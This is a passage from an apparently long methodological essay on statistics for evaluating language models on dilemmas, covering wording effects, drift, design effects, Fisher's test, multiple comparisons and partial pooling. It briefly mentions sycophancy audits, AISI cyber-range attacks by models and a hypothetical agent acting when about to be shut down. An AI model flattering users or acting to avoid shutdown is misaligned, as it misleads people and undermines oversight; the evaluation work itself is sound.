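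A unanimous cell does not show whether the model would answer the same way if the dilemma were worded differently. When the prompt described the situation, GPT-4o and o3-mini both answered Yes 100 times out of 100. On the other wordings in the table, o3-mini always answered Yes, while GPT-4o's Yes rate fell as low as 14%.

Agreement across several wordings is better evidence, but it can also mislead. Himmelreich's seventh wording asked whether the user should *not* pull the lever, so Yes meant leaving it alone. GPT-4o-mini still answered Yes 91 times out of 100, which suggests that its high rates on the other wordings are due in large part to a tendency to answer Yes. The o3-mini model passed this check, with no Yes answers.

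Much of GPT-4o's low rate on the original wording comes from the 69 answers that refused or gave no clear choice. Himmelreich attributes these non-answers to the advisory question "Should I…?", but the prompt that described the situation used the same question and got 100 Yes answers, so the question can't be the whole explanation. The original prompt only named the problem, which may also have contributed, since GPT-4o asked which version the user meant in some of the unclear replies. Refusals also can't explain the last row of the table, where the question was "Should you pull the lever?" GPT-4o made a choice in 97 of 100 answers there, and 59 of those were No.

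The pattern across models was different on the footbridge dilemma, where GPT-4o never answered Yes on any of four wordings. The o3-mini model answered Yes 2% of the time on the original wording, where it mostly refused, and 71% of the time when the prompt described the situation. GPT-4o-mini answered Yes at most 7% of the time on three wordings and 92% of the time when asked whether pushing the person is morally permissible. A model that is stable on one dilemma may therefore be unstable on another.

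GPT-4o-mini's 92% also raises the question of which texts count as wordings of the same dilemma. Himmelreich treats the reformulations as equivalent, but an act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a person could consistently answer Yes to "Is it permissible?" and No to "Should I?". Reversing the order of the options leaves the question unchanged, so a different answer is inconsistent. An evaluator has to decide which changes leave the question unchanged before averaging over them.

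These are older models from one company, released between July 2024 and April 2025. The problem persists in the ten newer models that Pochampally tested, where changing the question format shifted overall act rates by up to 4 points for the steadiest model and by more than 50 for the least steady.

### The same prompt nine days later

GPT-4o's Yes rate on the original trolley prompt was 30% on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March, with the same model version and settings. If the rate had stayed at 30%, 14 or fewer Yes answers out of 100 would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Pfeffer and colleagues used the same version and prompt earlier, and their figures differ from both.

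| Data | Answers | Yes | No | Unclear | Refused | Yes among Yes and No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues, probably late 2024 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Himmelreich, 5 March 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 13.7% | 59% |
| Himmelreich, 14 March 2026 | 100 | 14% | 17% | 48% | 21% | 45% |

The Yes rate fell mostly because GPT-4o chose Yes or No less often. Between the two dates in March, the share of answers that made a choice fell from 51% to 31%. If the split between Yes and No had stayed the same, the Yes rate would have been about 18%, close to the 14% observed. The share of choices that were Yes also fell, from 59% to 45% (last column), but this fall rests on only 31 choices and could easily be chance. This is good evidence that GPT-4o became less likely to choose, but little evidence that its answer to the trolley problem changed when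 it did choose.

Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. He could not check because he had not saved the *system fingerprint*, a field in OpenAI's responses that identifies the configuration behind each answer. He now recommends recording it for every answer. He had put the original prompts for both dilemmas to all four models on both dates, and only one of the eight combinations of model and dilemma drifted. In the other seven, the Yes rate moved by about 5 points at most, which is within chance.

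In a cell of five answers, GPT-4o's change raised the probability of getting no Yes from 16% on the first date to 47% on the second. An evaluator who collects every answer in one sitting can't detect such a change, no matter how many they collect. A claim about how a model behaves over several months therefore requires answers from several dates, even if the model's version number never changes.

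### The error that repetition leaves

Suppose an evaluator wants the folder agent's average deletion rate over all reasonable wordings. The underlying rate is 90% for half of the wordings and 30% for the other half, so the average is 60%. If the evaluator picks one wording and asks it a thousand times, the result will be close to 90% or 30%, which is about 30 points from the average either way.

Two variances describe the situation. The variance *between* wordings, *B*, is the average squared distance of their underlying rates from the mean, here 0.3², or 0.09. The variance *within* a wording, *W*, comes from the randomness of single answers. For a wording with underlying rate *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at a rate of 90% and 0.21 at 30%, so the average is 0.15. If the evaluator draws *m* wordings at random and collects *k* answers to each, then

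variance of the estimate = *B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*)

and the standard error is its square root. More answers per wording reduce only the second term. To reduce the first, the evaluator needs more wordings.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.08 |
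| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |

Five answers spread over five wordings give a better estimate of the average than 100 answers to one wording. With one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 0.30, the square root of *B*.

Spreading the answers across wordings also makes a unanimous result rarer and more informative. One randomly chosen wording, asked five times, gives an act rate of 100% about 30% of the time and 0% about 8% of the time. If the evaluator instead asks five random wordings once each, all five answers are deletions 8% of the time, and none is a deletion 1% of the time. Averaged over wordings, each answer has a 60% chance of being a deletion, so the five answers behave like independent draws at that rate. Five deletions out of five then give an exact 95% interval of 48% to 100% for the average rate over wordings. If all five answers come from one wording, the interval is the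 same but applies only to that wording. However, an evaluator who asks each wording only once can't see how consistent the agent is on any of them.

*B* is unknown in advance and can't be estimated from answers to one wording, however many there are. For GPT-4o on the six trolley wordings in the table above, the mean Yes rate is 61%, *B* is about 0.19 and *W* is about 0.08. If those six were a random sample of wordings, the standard error for one wording asked 100 times would be 0.43. For o3-mini, *B* is zero on the same six wordings, so any one of them would have been enough to estimate the mean Yes rate across all six.

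In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 answers to each prompt from every model. Differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the choice of prompt for 48% (including effects that differed from model to model), and repeated answers to the same prompt for only 11%. For the number of ideas, repeated answers accounted for more of the variance (34%) than prompts did (about 15%). The balance can therefore differ even between two measurements of the same replies. These figures can't be carried over to dilemmas. Half of the prompts were also deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, which probably change the replies more than a paraphrase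 would.

The formula also shows when repetition is worth paying for. If a new wording costs *c* times as much as one more answer, the best number of answers per wording is

*k* = √(*c* × *W*/*B*)

In the folder example, the best *k* is about 6 if writing and checking a wording takes as many resources as collecting 20 answers, and about 1 if a new wording takes no more than one answer. So a cell of five answers can be sensible in a design with many wordings, but further repeats add little. *GYROval* cites an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

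### How many answers a set of answers is worth

The *intra-class correlation*, written *ρ*, expresses the same two variances as one number:

*ρ* = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

*ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between wordings, and it equals the correlation between two answers to the same randomly chosen wording. If every wording has the same underlying rate, *ρ* is 0. If the model always answers a given wording the same way but its answer differs between wordings, *ρ* is 1. In the folder example, *ρ* is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375.

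The *design effect* converts this correlation into a loss of information. The formula comes from Kish's work on survey sampling:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*k* − 1)

The *effective sample size* is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally well. Five answers to one wording of the folder dilemma have a design effect of 2.5, so their effective sample size is 2. A hundred answers to the same wording have an effective sample size of 2.6, and more answers can never raise it above 1/*ρ*, or 2.7.

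For a nearly deterministic model, *ρ* is close to 1 and the repeats barely improve an estimate of the average. In *GYROval*, the answers cluster by test item rather than by wording, but the arithmetic is the same. Twenty models answered 225 items 30 or 50 times each at temperature 0, and the median *ρ* was 0.985. The 6,338 to 11,200 answers from each model carried only as much information as 214 to 296 independent ones, or roughly one per item. *GYROval* therefore calculated one proportion per item and based its analysis on those proportions. Treating every answer as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

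The loss can be large even when *ρ* is small. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Each variant answered 350 prompts, including demands for praise and claims built on false premises, under three sets of system instructions. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight variants and scored the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. Each prompt accounts for about 25 responses, and *ρ* is only 0.171, probably because responses to the same prompt came from different models under different instructions. The design effect is still 5.15, so the 8,830 responses provide about as much information as 1,716 independent ones.

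Keough published confidence intervals that treat all 8,830 responses as independent, and reports that they are about 2.3 times too narrow (the square root of 5.15). Keough leaves them uncorrected because the main effects still appear in an analysis by prompt. That reasoning is plausible for the comparison between three generations of Gemini, because all three answered the same prompts. A prompt that draws flattery from every model raises all three averages, so its effect largely cancels out of the differences. The effect remains in any estimate of how sycophantic a single generation is, so that estimate needs a wider interval.

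### Whether answers from one model can be independent

Himmelreich lists as a limitation of his study that repeated sampling from one model violates the independence assumption of standard tests of proportions. If that were true without qualification, the single-cell intervals in the earlier sections would also be invalid.

The objection treats a claim about one wording and a claim about the dilemma in general as the same claim. For a claim about one wording, the answers are independent if each comes from a fresh conversation, the random draws are separate and the service does not change. Given the underlying rate, the first answer doesn't change the probability of the second, just as one toss of a coin doesn't change the probability of the next. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate will think a second deletion more likely after seeing the first, but only because the first is evidence about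 the rate. The standard intervals are designed for estimating an unknown rate in this way.

The objection is correct for a claim about all wordings, because five answers to one wording are not five independent pieces of evidence about the agent's average. If the first answer is a deletion, the evaluator has probably drawn a wording that favours deletion, so the other four answers to that wording are likely to be deletions too. In the folder example, the chance of a deletion is 60% for a new wording but 75% for a second answer to a wording whose first answer was a deletion.

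Repeated answers to one wording may not be independent, and an evaluator can look for signs of this by comparing early answers with late ones. Himmelreich divided GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley answers of 5 March into four consecutive groups of 250 and found Yes rates between 30.0% and 30.4%. He concludes that nothing drifted during the session. But the groups agree more closely than independent answers normally would. By chance alone, the highest and lowest groups would usually differ by about 6 points, and a split this even would occur about once in 750 sessions. This may be a coincidence. The result is evidence against drift, but it does little to show that the answers were independent.

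### Averaging over question forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a method for separating the wording from the choice in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They surveyed 28 models on 687 moral scenarios with a clearly preferable action and 680 without one. They put every scenario to each model in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in both orders. One template asked for A or B, another asked the model to repeat its preferred option, and the third asked for a yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. They collected five answers per form for each clear scenario and ten for each ambiguous one, all at temperature 1.

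They call the average over the six forms the *marginal action likelihood*. It estimates how often a model would choose an action if someone picked one of the forms at random. An average of 50% can arise in two very different ways, though. The model may be undecided on every form, or it may always choose the action on three forms and never on the other three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report two more numbers:

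| Model's behaviour on six forms | Average | Uncertainty within forms | Consistency between forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every form | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% on three forms, 0% on three | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% on every form | 100% | 0 | 1 |

Uncertainty is the entropy of the answers to one form, averaged over forms. It is 0 when the answers never vary and 1 when they split evenly. Consistency falls from 1 as the rates on different forms move apart. With five answers per form, chance distorts both estimates. A model that was undecided on every form would on average appear to have an uncertainty of about 0.83 and a consistency of about 0.86, so it would look somewhat more decided and less consistent than it is.

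Most of the 28 models gave fairly certain answers within each form, but they differed in whether their answers agreed between forms. On the clear scenarios, the largest commercial models of the time were certain and consistent, while three small OpenAI models were certain but inconsistent. Manual inspection traced the inconsistency to the order of the options and to differences between the templates. If each scenario had been asked five times in only one form, both groups would have produced many unanimous cells.

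Scherrer and colleagues averaged the six forms with equal weights. They say the choice of weights is up to the analyst, because nobody knows how often users choose each possible wording. They also left out invalid answers and entered 50% for any form that produced no valid answer. A model that always chose the action on five forms and always refused on the sixth would thus average 92%, with its refusals counted as indecision.

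Later work found that even smaller changes matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Using 50,000 scenarios, they reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences often reversed. The large number of scenarios did not prevent this, because every scenario used the same labels and so shared the same error.

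The original scenarios had a second flaw. Some attributes, such as the age of the people at risk, appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model that merely favoured a label seemed to have a moral preference. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models turned out to be choosing at random on several attributes. The models are old and mostly small, so the result does not show that current ones are equally fragile.

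The two studies disagree on whether dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording. Oh and Demberg report that models answered scenarios without a moral conflict accurately however the prompt was varied, which suggests that wording matters most when neither option is clearly right. Scherrer and colleagues found that models were about as consistent between forms of the question on ambiguous scenarios as on clear ones. The studies used different models and different measures of stability, so neither settles the matter. An evaluator should therefore run the wording check on the dilemmas, because a model that passes it on easy cases may not pass it on dilemmas.

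## Comparing small cells and reading tables of many

Comparing two cells in a results table requires a calculation that uses both together. If one agent deleted the thumbnail in five answers out of five and another in two out of five, most readers will conclude that the first is readier to delete files. The exact 95% intervals for the agents' underlying rates, 48% to 100% and 5% to 85%, overlap a good deal, but two intervals can overlap even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

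### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test assumes that both agents have the same underlying rate, so the deletions are equally likely to fall among any of the answers. If one agent deletes in all five of its answers and the other in none of its five, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten answers are deletions. One of these arrangements gives all the deletions to the first agent, and one gives them all to the second. The probability of such a lopsided split is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

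This probability is the *p-value*. It is two-sided because it includes splits in favour of either agent. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

If one agent deletes in five out of five answers and another in two out of five, there are 120 ways to place the seven deletions among the ten answers. In ten of these, the first agent has five deletions and the second has two, and in another ten the numbers are reversed. The p-value is therefore 20/120, or about 0.17. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other pairs of cells.

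| First agent | Second agent | Possible arrangements | At least as lopsided | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 0/1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3/3 | 0/3 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 5/5 | 0/5 | 252 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 5/5 | 1/5 | 210 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 5/5 | 2/5 | 120 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 5/5 | 3/5 | 45 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 10/10 | 5/10 | 15,504 | 504 | 0.03 |

With one answer from each agent, no result can be evidence of a difference, and with three, even opposite extremes are not significant. Five answers each can separate an agent that always deletes from one that almost never does, but not from one that deletes often. A p-value of 0.17 also doesn't show that two agents are alike. If the first agent always deletes, the chance of a significant result depends on the second agent's underlying rate and on the number of answers:

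| Answers from each agent | Second agent deletes 50% of the time | Second agent deletes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 62% | 3% |
| 20 | 99% | 37% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 84% |

An evaluator who wants to tell "always" from "four times out of five" therefore needs about 40 answers from each agent.

The usual error bar has no width for a unanimous cell, so it doesn't help when comparing two such cells either. If one agent deletes five times out of five and the other never does, the calculated difference is exactly 100 points, with no uncertainty.

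Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals from Fisher's method never fall short of their stated coverage but are too wide on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian comparison instead. With uniform priors, five deletions out of five against two out of five give a 97% probability that the first agent has the higher underlying rate. Neither this result nor Fisher's p-value of 0.17 rules out equal rates at the 95% level, although the 97% sounds much stronger. The remaining 3% is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the Bayesian interval for the difference just includes zero.

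The two numbers differ because Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, a 1969 result by Altham that Bowyer and colleagues cite. For the two agents, these would be priors weighted as heavily as possible against the observed difference. With them, the probability that the first agent really deletes less often than the second is 8.3%, exactly half the two-sided p-value.

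### Six attempts out of ten against three

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a real comparison of this kind in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. It tested models on "The Last Ones", a *cyber range*, or simulated company network, that a model has to attack in 32 steps. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

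The nine successes can fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and 62,120 of these split them at least as unevenly as six to three. This gives a p-value of 0.37, so two equally capable models would often differ this much. Under uniform priors, there is a 90% probability that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate, but this doesn't establish a ranking. If the same success rates held over more attempts, the p-value would be 0.11 with 20 attempts per model and about 0.04 with 30. A single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so it is understandable that the Institute stopped at ten.

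The Institute also plots the average number of steps that each model completed. Attempts that fail at step 3 and step 30 count the same in a success rate but differently in this average, so the average can be used to distinguish two models after fewer attempts. Dilemmas with a single choice between acting and not acting have no such finer measure.

Mythos Preview completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. If an earlier model had failed all of ten attempts, the p-value for the difference would be 0.21. The three successes nevertheless prove that Mythos Preview can complete the range.

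In the Institute's separate set of shorter cyber tasks, unanimous cells hide any difference between the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The Institute uses these tasks to estimate how long a task each model can complete reliably, and the many perfect scores make the upper limits of its estimates very high.

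### False differences in a long table

The more cells a table has, the more likely it is that some of them differ by chance. If the two folder agents were copies of one model, with an underlying act rate of 80% on each of 50 dilemmas, and both answered every dilemma five times, their observed act rates would differ by 40 points or more on about 11 dilemmas, and by 60 points or more on about two. A reader looking for contrasts between the agents would find many, all due to chance.

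Nearly all of these contrasts would be non-significant under Fisher's test, because with five answers each, only a gap of 80 points or more is significant. Two copies of a model that both have an act rate of 80% show such a gap about once in 210 comparisons. But ten copies form 45 pairs, which makes 2,250 comparisons across 50 dilemmas. At that rate, about ten comparisons will be significant even though all the copies are identical.

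Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the problem on larger samples. In each of 2,000 simulations, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and a test compared each of the six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have given 26%, but these tests partly overlap because each model appears in three pairs.

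The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the share of simulations with a false difference to 4%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six older models on 1,497 real questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three did afterwards.

Even very large tests can leave neighbouring ranks in doubt. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed a table from the Llama 3 report of nine models tested on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent ranks were no longer significant after correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. Three is an upper bound because Chandrahas had only the overall scores and could not compare the models' answers question by question.

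With five answers in each cell, no difference between two cells is significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven or more comparisons, even if one agent always deletes and the other never does. The lowest p-value that Fisher's test can give for cells of this size is 0.008, and the Bonferroni threshold for seven comparisons is 0.0071. With 50 comparisons, a difference between 0% and 100% is significant only if each cell has at least seven answers. With 2,250 comparisons, each cell needs at least ten.

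An evaluator can avoid this problem by working in two rounds. In the first, they collect a few answers to every dilemma and use them only to pick the three dilemmas with the largest contrasts between agents. In the second, they collect perhaps 20 new answers from each agent on those three dilemmas and test only the new answers, so the correction covers three comparisons instead of 50. Including the old answers in the test would reintroduce chance differences from the first round.

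### Small cells at both ends of a ranking

In *The Most Dangerous Equation*, Wainer (2007) collected cases in which people misread this kind of variation. The equation gives the standard error of an average, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. In one case, the US counties with the lowest kidney cancer rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, have small populations, and lie in the Midwest, the South and the West. In a county of 100 people, a single death makes the difference between one of the lowest rates and one of the highest. A reader who saw only the counties with the lowest rates could easily credit clean air and fresh food.

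Wainer and a colleague found the same pattern in the fifth-grade reading scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest (3% of all schools), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. Nine of the 50 worst schools were also among the 50 smallest. Supporters of small schools had pointed to results like the first.

A table of act rates will do the same if its cells differ in size. If a model has an underlying rate of 80% on 50 dilemmas, and the evaluator collects three answers to half of them and ten to the other half, the expected results are:

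| Answers per dilemma | Dilemmas | Act rate of 100% | Act rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

Most of the dilemmas at the top of the ranking, and nearly all of those at the bottom, are ones with three answers.

Evaluators rarely plan cells of such different sizes, but refusals can produce them. If a study leaves refusals out of the denominator, the dilemmas that a model refuses most often have the fewest remaining answers, so they will cluster at both ends of the ranking. A reader may then conclude that the model takes extreme positions on the most sensitive questions. Printing the number of answers in each cell makes this problem easy to spot.

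### Extreme cells on a second run

Even when cells are the same size, those chosen for being extreme usually become less extreme when the evaluator asks again. A cell reaches five out of five partly because its underlying rate is high and partly by luck, and the luck does not carry over to new answers.

If the underlying act rates of 50 dilemmas are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about eight cells will show five acts out of five. If the evaluator then repeats those eight dilemmas with the same model, the average act rate will be about 86%, and only about half of the cells will be unanimous again.

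The fall from 100% to 86% can easily be mistaken for an effect of training. Suppose a developer sees the eight dilemmas with an act rate of 100%, trains the model to be more careful, and tests the new version on those eight. The act rate will probably be lower even if the training had no effect. To measure the effect of the training, the developer has to collect fresh answers from the old version too.

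Wainer notes that economists have made this mistake, attributing a drift towards the average to economic forces. The statistical remedy is what Wainer calls Kelley's equation, which places the best estimate of a true value between the observed value and the average of its group.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling applies this idea to act rates by estimating each cell's underlying rate from both its own answers and the spread of rates across the other cells. The most convenient description of that spread is the *beta distribution*, which covers the range from 0% to 100% and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If both parameters are large, the rates cluster around the mean. If both are 1, the rates are spread evenly, which is the uniform prior. If both are below 1, the rates pile up near 0% and 100%.

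For a dilemma with *n* answers, the estimate of the underlying rate is

estimate = (*a* + acts) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The formula treats what the evaluator knows about the other dilemmas as *a* additional acts and *b* additional non-acts. The more answers a cell has, the less these additions matter. The table shows the formula's results for cells of five answers under three spreads.

| Acts out of five | Beta(6, 4) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.2, 0.2) |
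|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 41% |
| 0 | 40% | 14% | 4% |

Under Beta(6, 4), 95% of the underlying rates lie between 30% and 86%. Rates close to 100% are so rare that five deletions out of five are mostly luck, and the estimate falls from the observed 100% to 73%. Under Beta(0.2, 0.2), about a fifth of the dilemmas have rates above 99% and another fifth have rates below 1%, so the same five deletions probably come from a dilemma on which the agent nearly always deletes.

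The table of results gives the evaluator evidence about which spread is right. With five answers per dilemma, 15% of cells would be unanimous under Beta(6, 4), 33% under Beta(1, 1) and 71% under Beta(0.2, 0.2). The models Pochampally tested gave five identical answers in 53% to 94% of scenarios, which fits a distribution with most of its weight near 0% and 100%. Pulling the estimates for their unanimous cells far towards the middle would therefore make those estimates worse.

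An evaluator can also calculate the parameters from the variance between dilemmas, *B*, and the average variance within them, *W*, both used above for wordings. For a beta distribution, *a* + *b* = *W*/*B*. Suppose the average act rate is 60%, and two answers to the same dilemma differ 16% of the time. *W* is half of that, or 0.08. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which leaves 0.16 for *B*. Then *a* + *b* is 0.5, and since the mean is 60%, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2. For a dilemma with five acts out of five, the estimated act rate is 5.3/5.5, or 96%. An evaluator with only one answer per dilemma can't do this calculation, because estimating *W* requires comparing answers to the same dilemma.

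Pooling also corrects for the selection of extreme cells. If the beta distribution describes the dilemmas well, cells with five acts out of five will, when rerun, have an average act rate equal to the pooled estimate, which is 86% in the example of evenly spread rates.

### When pooling misleads

The formula assumes that nothing known in advance distinguishes one dilemma from the rest. That assumption fails when a table mixes dilemmas of different kinds. For example, a table might contain 90 dilemmas about reversible actions, on which an agent's underlying rates average 90%, and ten about irreversible harm, on which they average 5%. A single beta distribution fitted to all 100 has an *a* of about 0.96 and a *b* of about 0.22. If the agent never acts in five answers to one of the harmful dilemmas, this distribution gives an estimate of 16%. That is four times the 4% estimated from the harmful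 dilemmas alone (with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19), because the larger group pulls the estimate up.

Pooling can also hide a danger. If an agent acts five times out of five on one of the harmful dilemmas, the distribution for the harmful group lowers its estimated act rate on that dilemma to 6/25, or 24%. That may be right if the dilemma is like the other nine. But if it is the only one in which the agent is about to be shut down, the agent may act on it nearly every time, and finding such exceptions is often the purpose of the evaluation. More answers to that dilemma would soon show which is the case. If the next 20 are also acts, the same formula gives 26/45, or 58%, and an evaluator should doubt that the dilemma belongs in the group. A table of pooled estimates should therefore always show the raw counts beside them.

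*Hierarchical models* pool data more flexibly. They estimate the spread and the individual rates together, and can include separate levels for the kind of dilemma, the dilemma itself and its wordings. *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general framework for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue there that advanced evaluations need this framework because their data are nested in several levels and each test is expensive.

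*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and on a benchmark for agents. Methods that ignored the data's hierarchical structure gave biased estimates, which can produce false differences between models. Resampling whole groups of results avoided that error, but its estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The hierarchical models are available in the HiBayES software.

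Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulated tasks, each containing several questions. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that allowed for this grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the test favoured that model because the simulated success rates followed the same beta distributions that the model assumes. Rates for real dilemmas may not follow these distributions, particularly when the dilemmas fall into two or three distinct kinds.

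### One answer to each of many dilemmas

An evaluator who only wants the average act rate doesn't need a good estimate for each dilemma. If a model answers 100 dilemmas once each and acts in 60 of them, every cell is at 0% or 100%. Each of these rates is nearly worthless as an estimate for its own dilemma, but their average, 60%, is still a good estimate of the average act rate. Its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points to either side.

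This works if the dilemmas are a random sample from a larger population. The 100 answers are then independent draws at the population's average act rate, however much the dilemmas differ. The same reasoning applies to single answers to randomly chosen wordings.

This approach comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from an unseen "super-population" and derives formulas for analysing and planning evaluations on that basis. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), motivates the approach by pointing out that a model that scores higher than another may have "gotten lucky in the choice of questions".

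A second answer to the same dilemma does not reduce that kind of luck. If the variance between dilemmas is 0.15 and the average rate is 60%, the variance within them is 0.09. Increasing the number of answers from one to five for each of the 100 dilemmas then reduces the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.1 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below 3.9. The table compares different ways of dividing 500 answers.

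| Dilemmas | Answers to each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 250 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.3 |

If adding a new dilemma takes as many resources as collecting 20 answers, then asking 100 dilemmas once takes about as many as asking 87 dilemmas four times. The second design has a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 4.9, so a few repeats are worthwhile at that ratio.

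Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it does not replace asking each dilemma several times. With one answer per dilemma, the standard error depends only on the average rate, so more consistent answers do not make the estimate more precise. A lower temperature can also change the average rate. Mandujano Reyes repeats Miller's advice never to adjust the temperature to reduce variance, and recommends measuring at the temperature at which the model will be used.

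Repeated answers help much more when the evaluator cares about a fixed set of dilemmas rather than a wider population. A developer who runs the same 100 dilemmas on every new version of a model may only want to know whether the average on those 100 has moved. The choice of dilemmas then adds no error, and the standard error is 3.0 points with one answer per dilemma and 1.3 with five. The developer can report the smaller figure for that set, but has to use 4.1 for any claim about dilemmas in general.

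The average over dilemmas, like an average over question forms, does not show how the act rate varies from one dilemma to the next. A model that always acts on 60 of the 100 dilemmas and never on the other 40 has the same expected average as one that acts 60% of the time on each. A second answer to each dilemma would help distinguish them, because the first model would always make the same choice again and the second would do so only 52% of the time. Averages over part of the table are also less reliable than the average over all of it. If ten of the dilemmas are medical, the average for those ten has a standard error of about 15 points.

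### Two models on the same dilemmas

Two models usually answer the same dilemmas, so a comparison of their averages can pair their answers by dilemma. Suppose both models act on 50 of 100 dilemmas, neither acts on 30, only the first acts on 15, and only the second acts on 5. Their act rates are 65% and 55%. Fisher's test treats the two sets of dilemmas as unrelated and gives a p-value of about 0.2.

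*McNemar's test* uses only the 20 dilemmas on which the models differ. If the models had the same average rate, each of these dilemmas would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would have a probability of 0.04. The result is significant because the 80 dilemmas on which the models agree no longer add noise.

How much pairing helps depends on how often the models agree. In Mandujano Reyes's data, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference by about a fifth, but five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it.

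Repeated answers to a single dilemma are not paired this way. The third answer from one agent is unrelated to the third answer from the other, so Fisher's test is the right one for comparing two cells. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which recommends methods for small evaluations, gives none for intervals on unpaired comparisons, because such comparisons are uncommon in AI evaluation.

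### Dilemmas that share a source

The case for many dilemmas with one answer each assumes that the dilemmas are drawn independently, but often they are not. Samway and colleagues' 640 dilemmas are all versions of one car crash, and many other sets come from a few templates with the names, numbers or stakes changed. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school maths problems generated from templates, to measure how much is lost when problems share templates.

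Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems for one small maths model and measured how much its score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent had about the same width in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

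Drawing problems from only a few sources reduces precision more when problems from the same source are more alike. On GSM-Symbolic, the templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in success between problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the project accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variance. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

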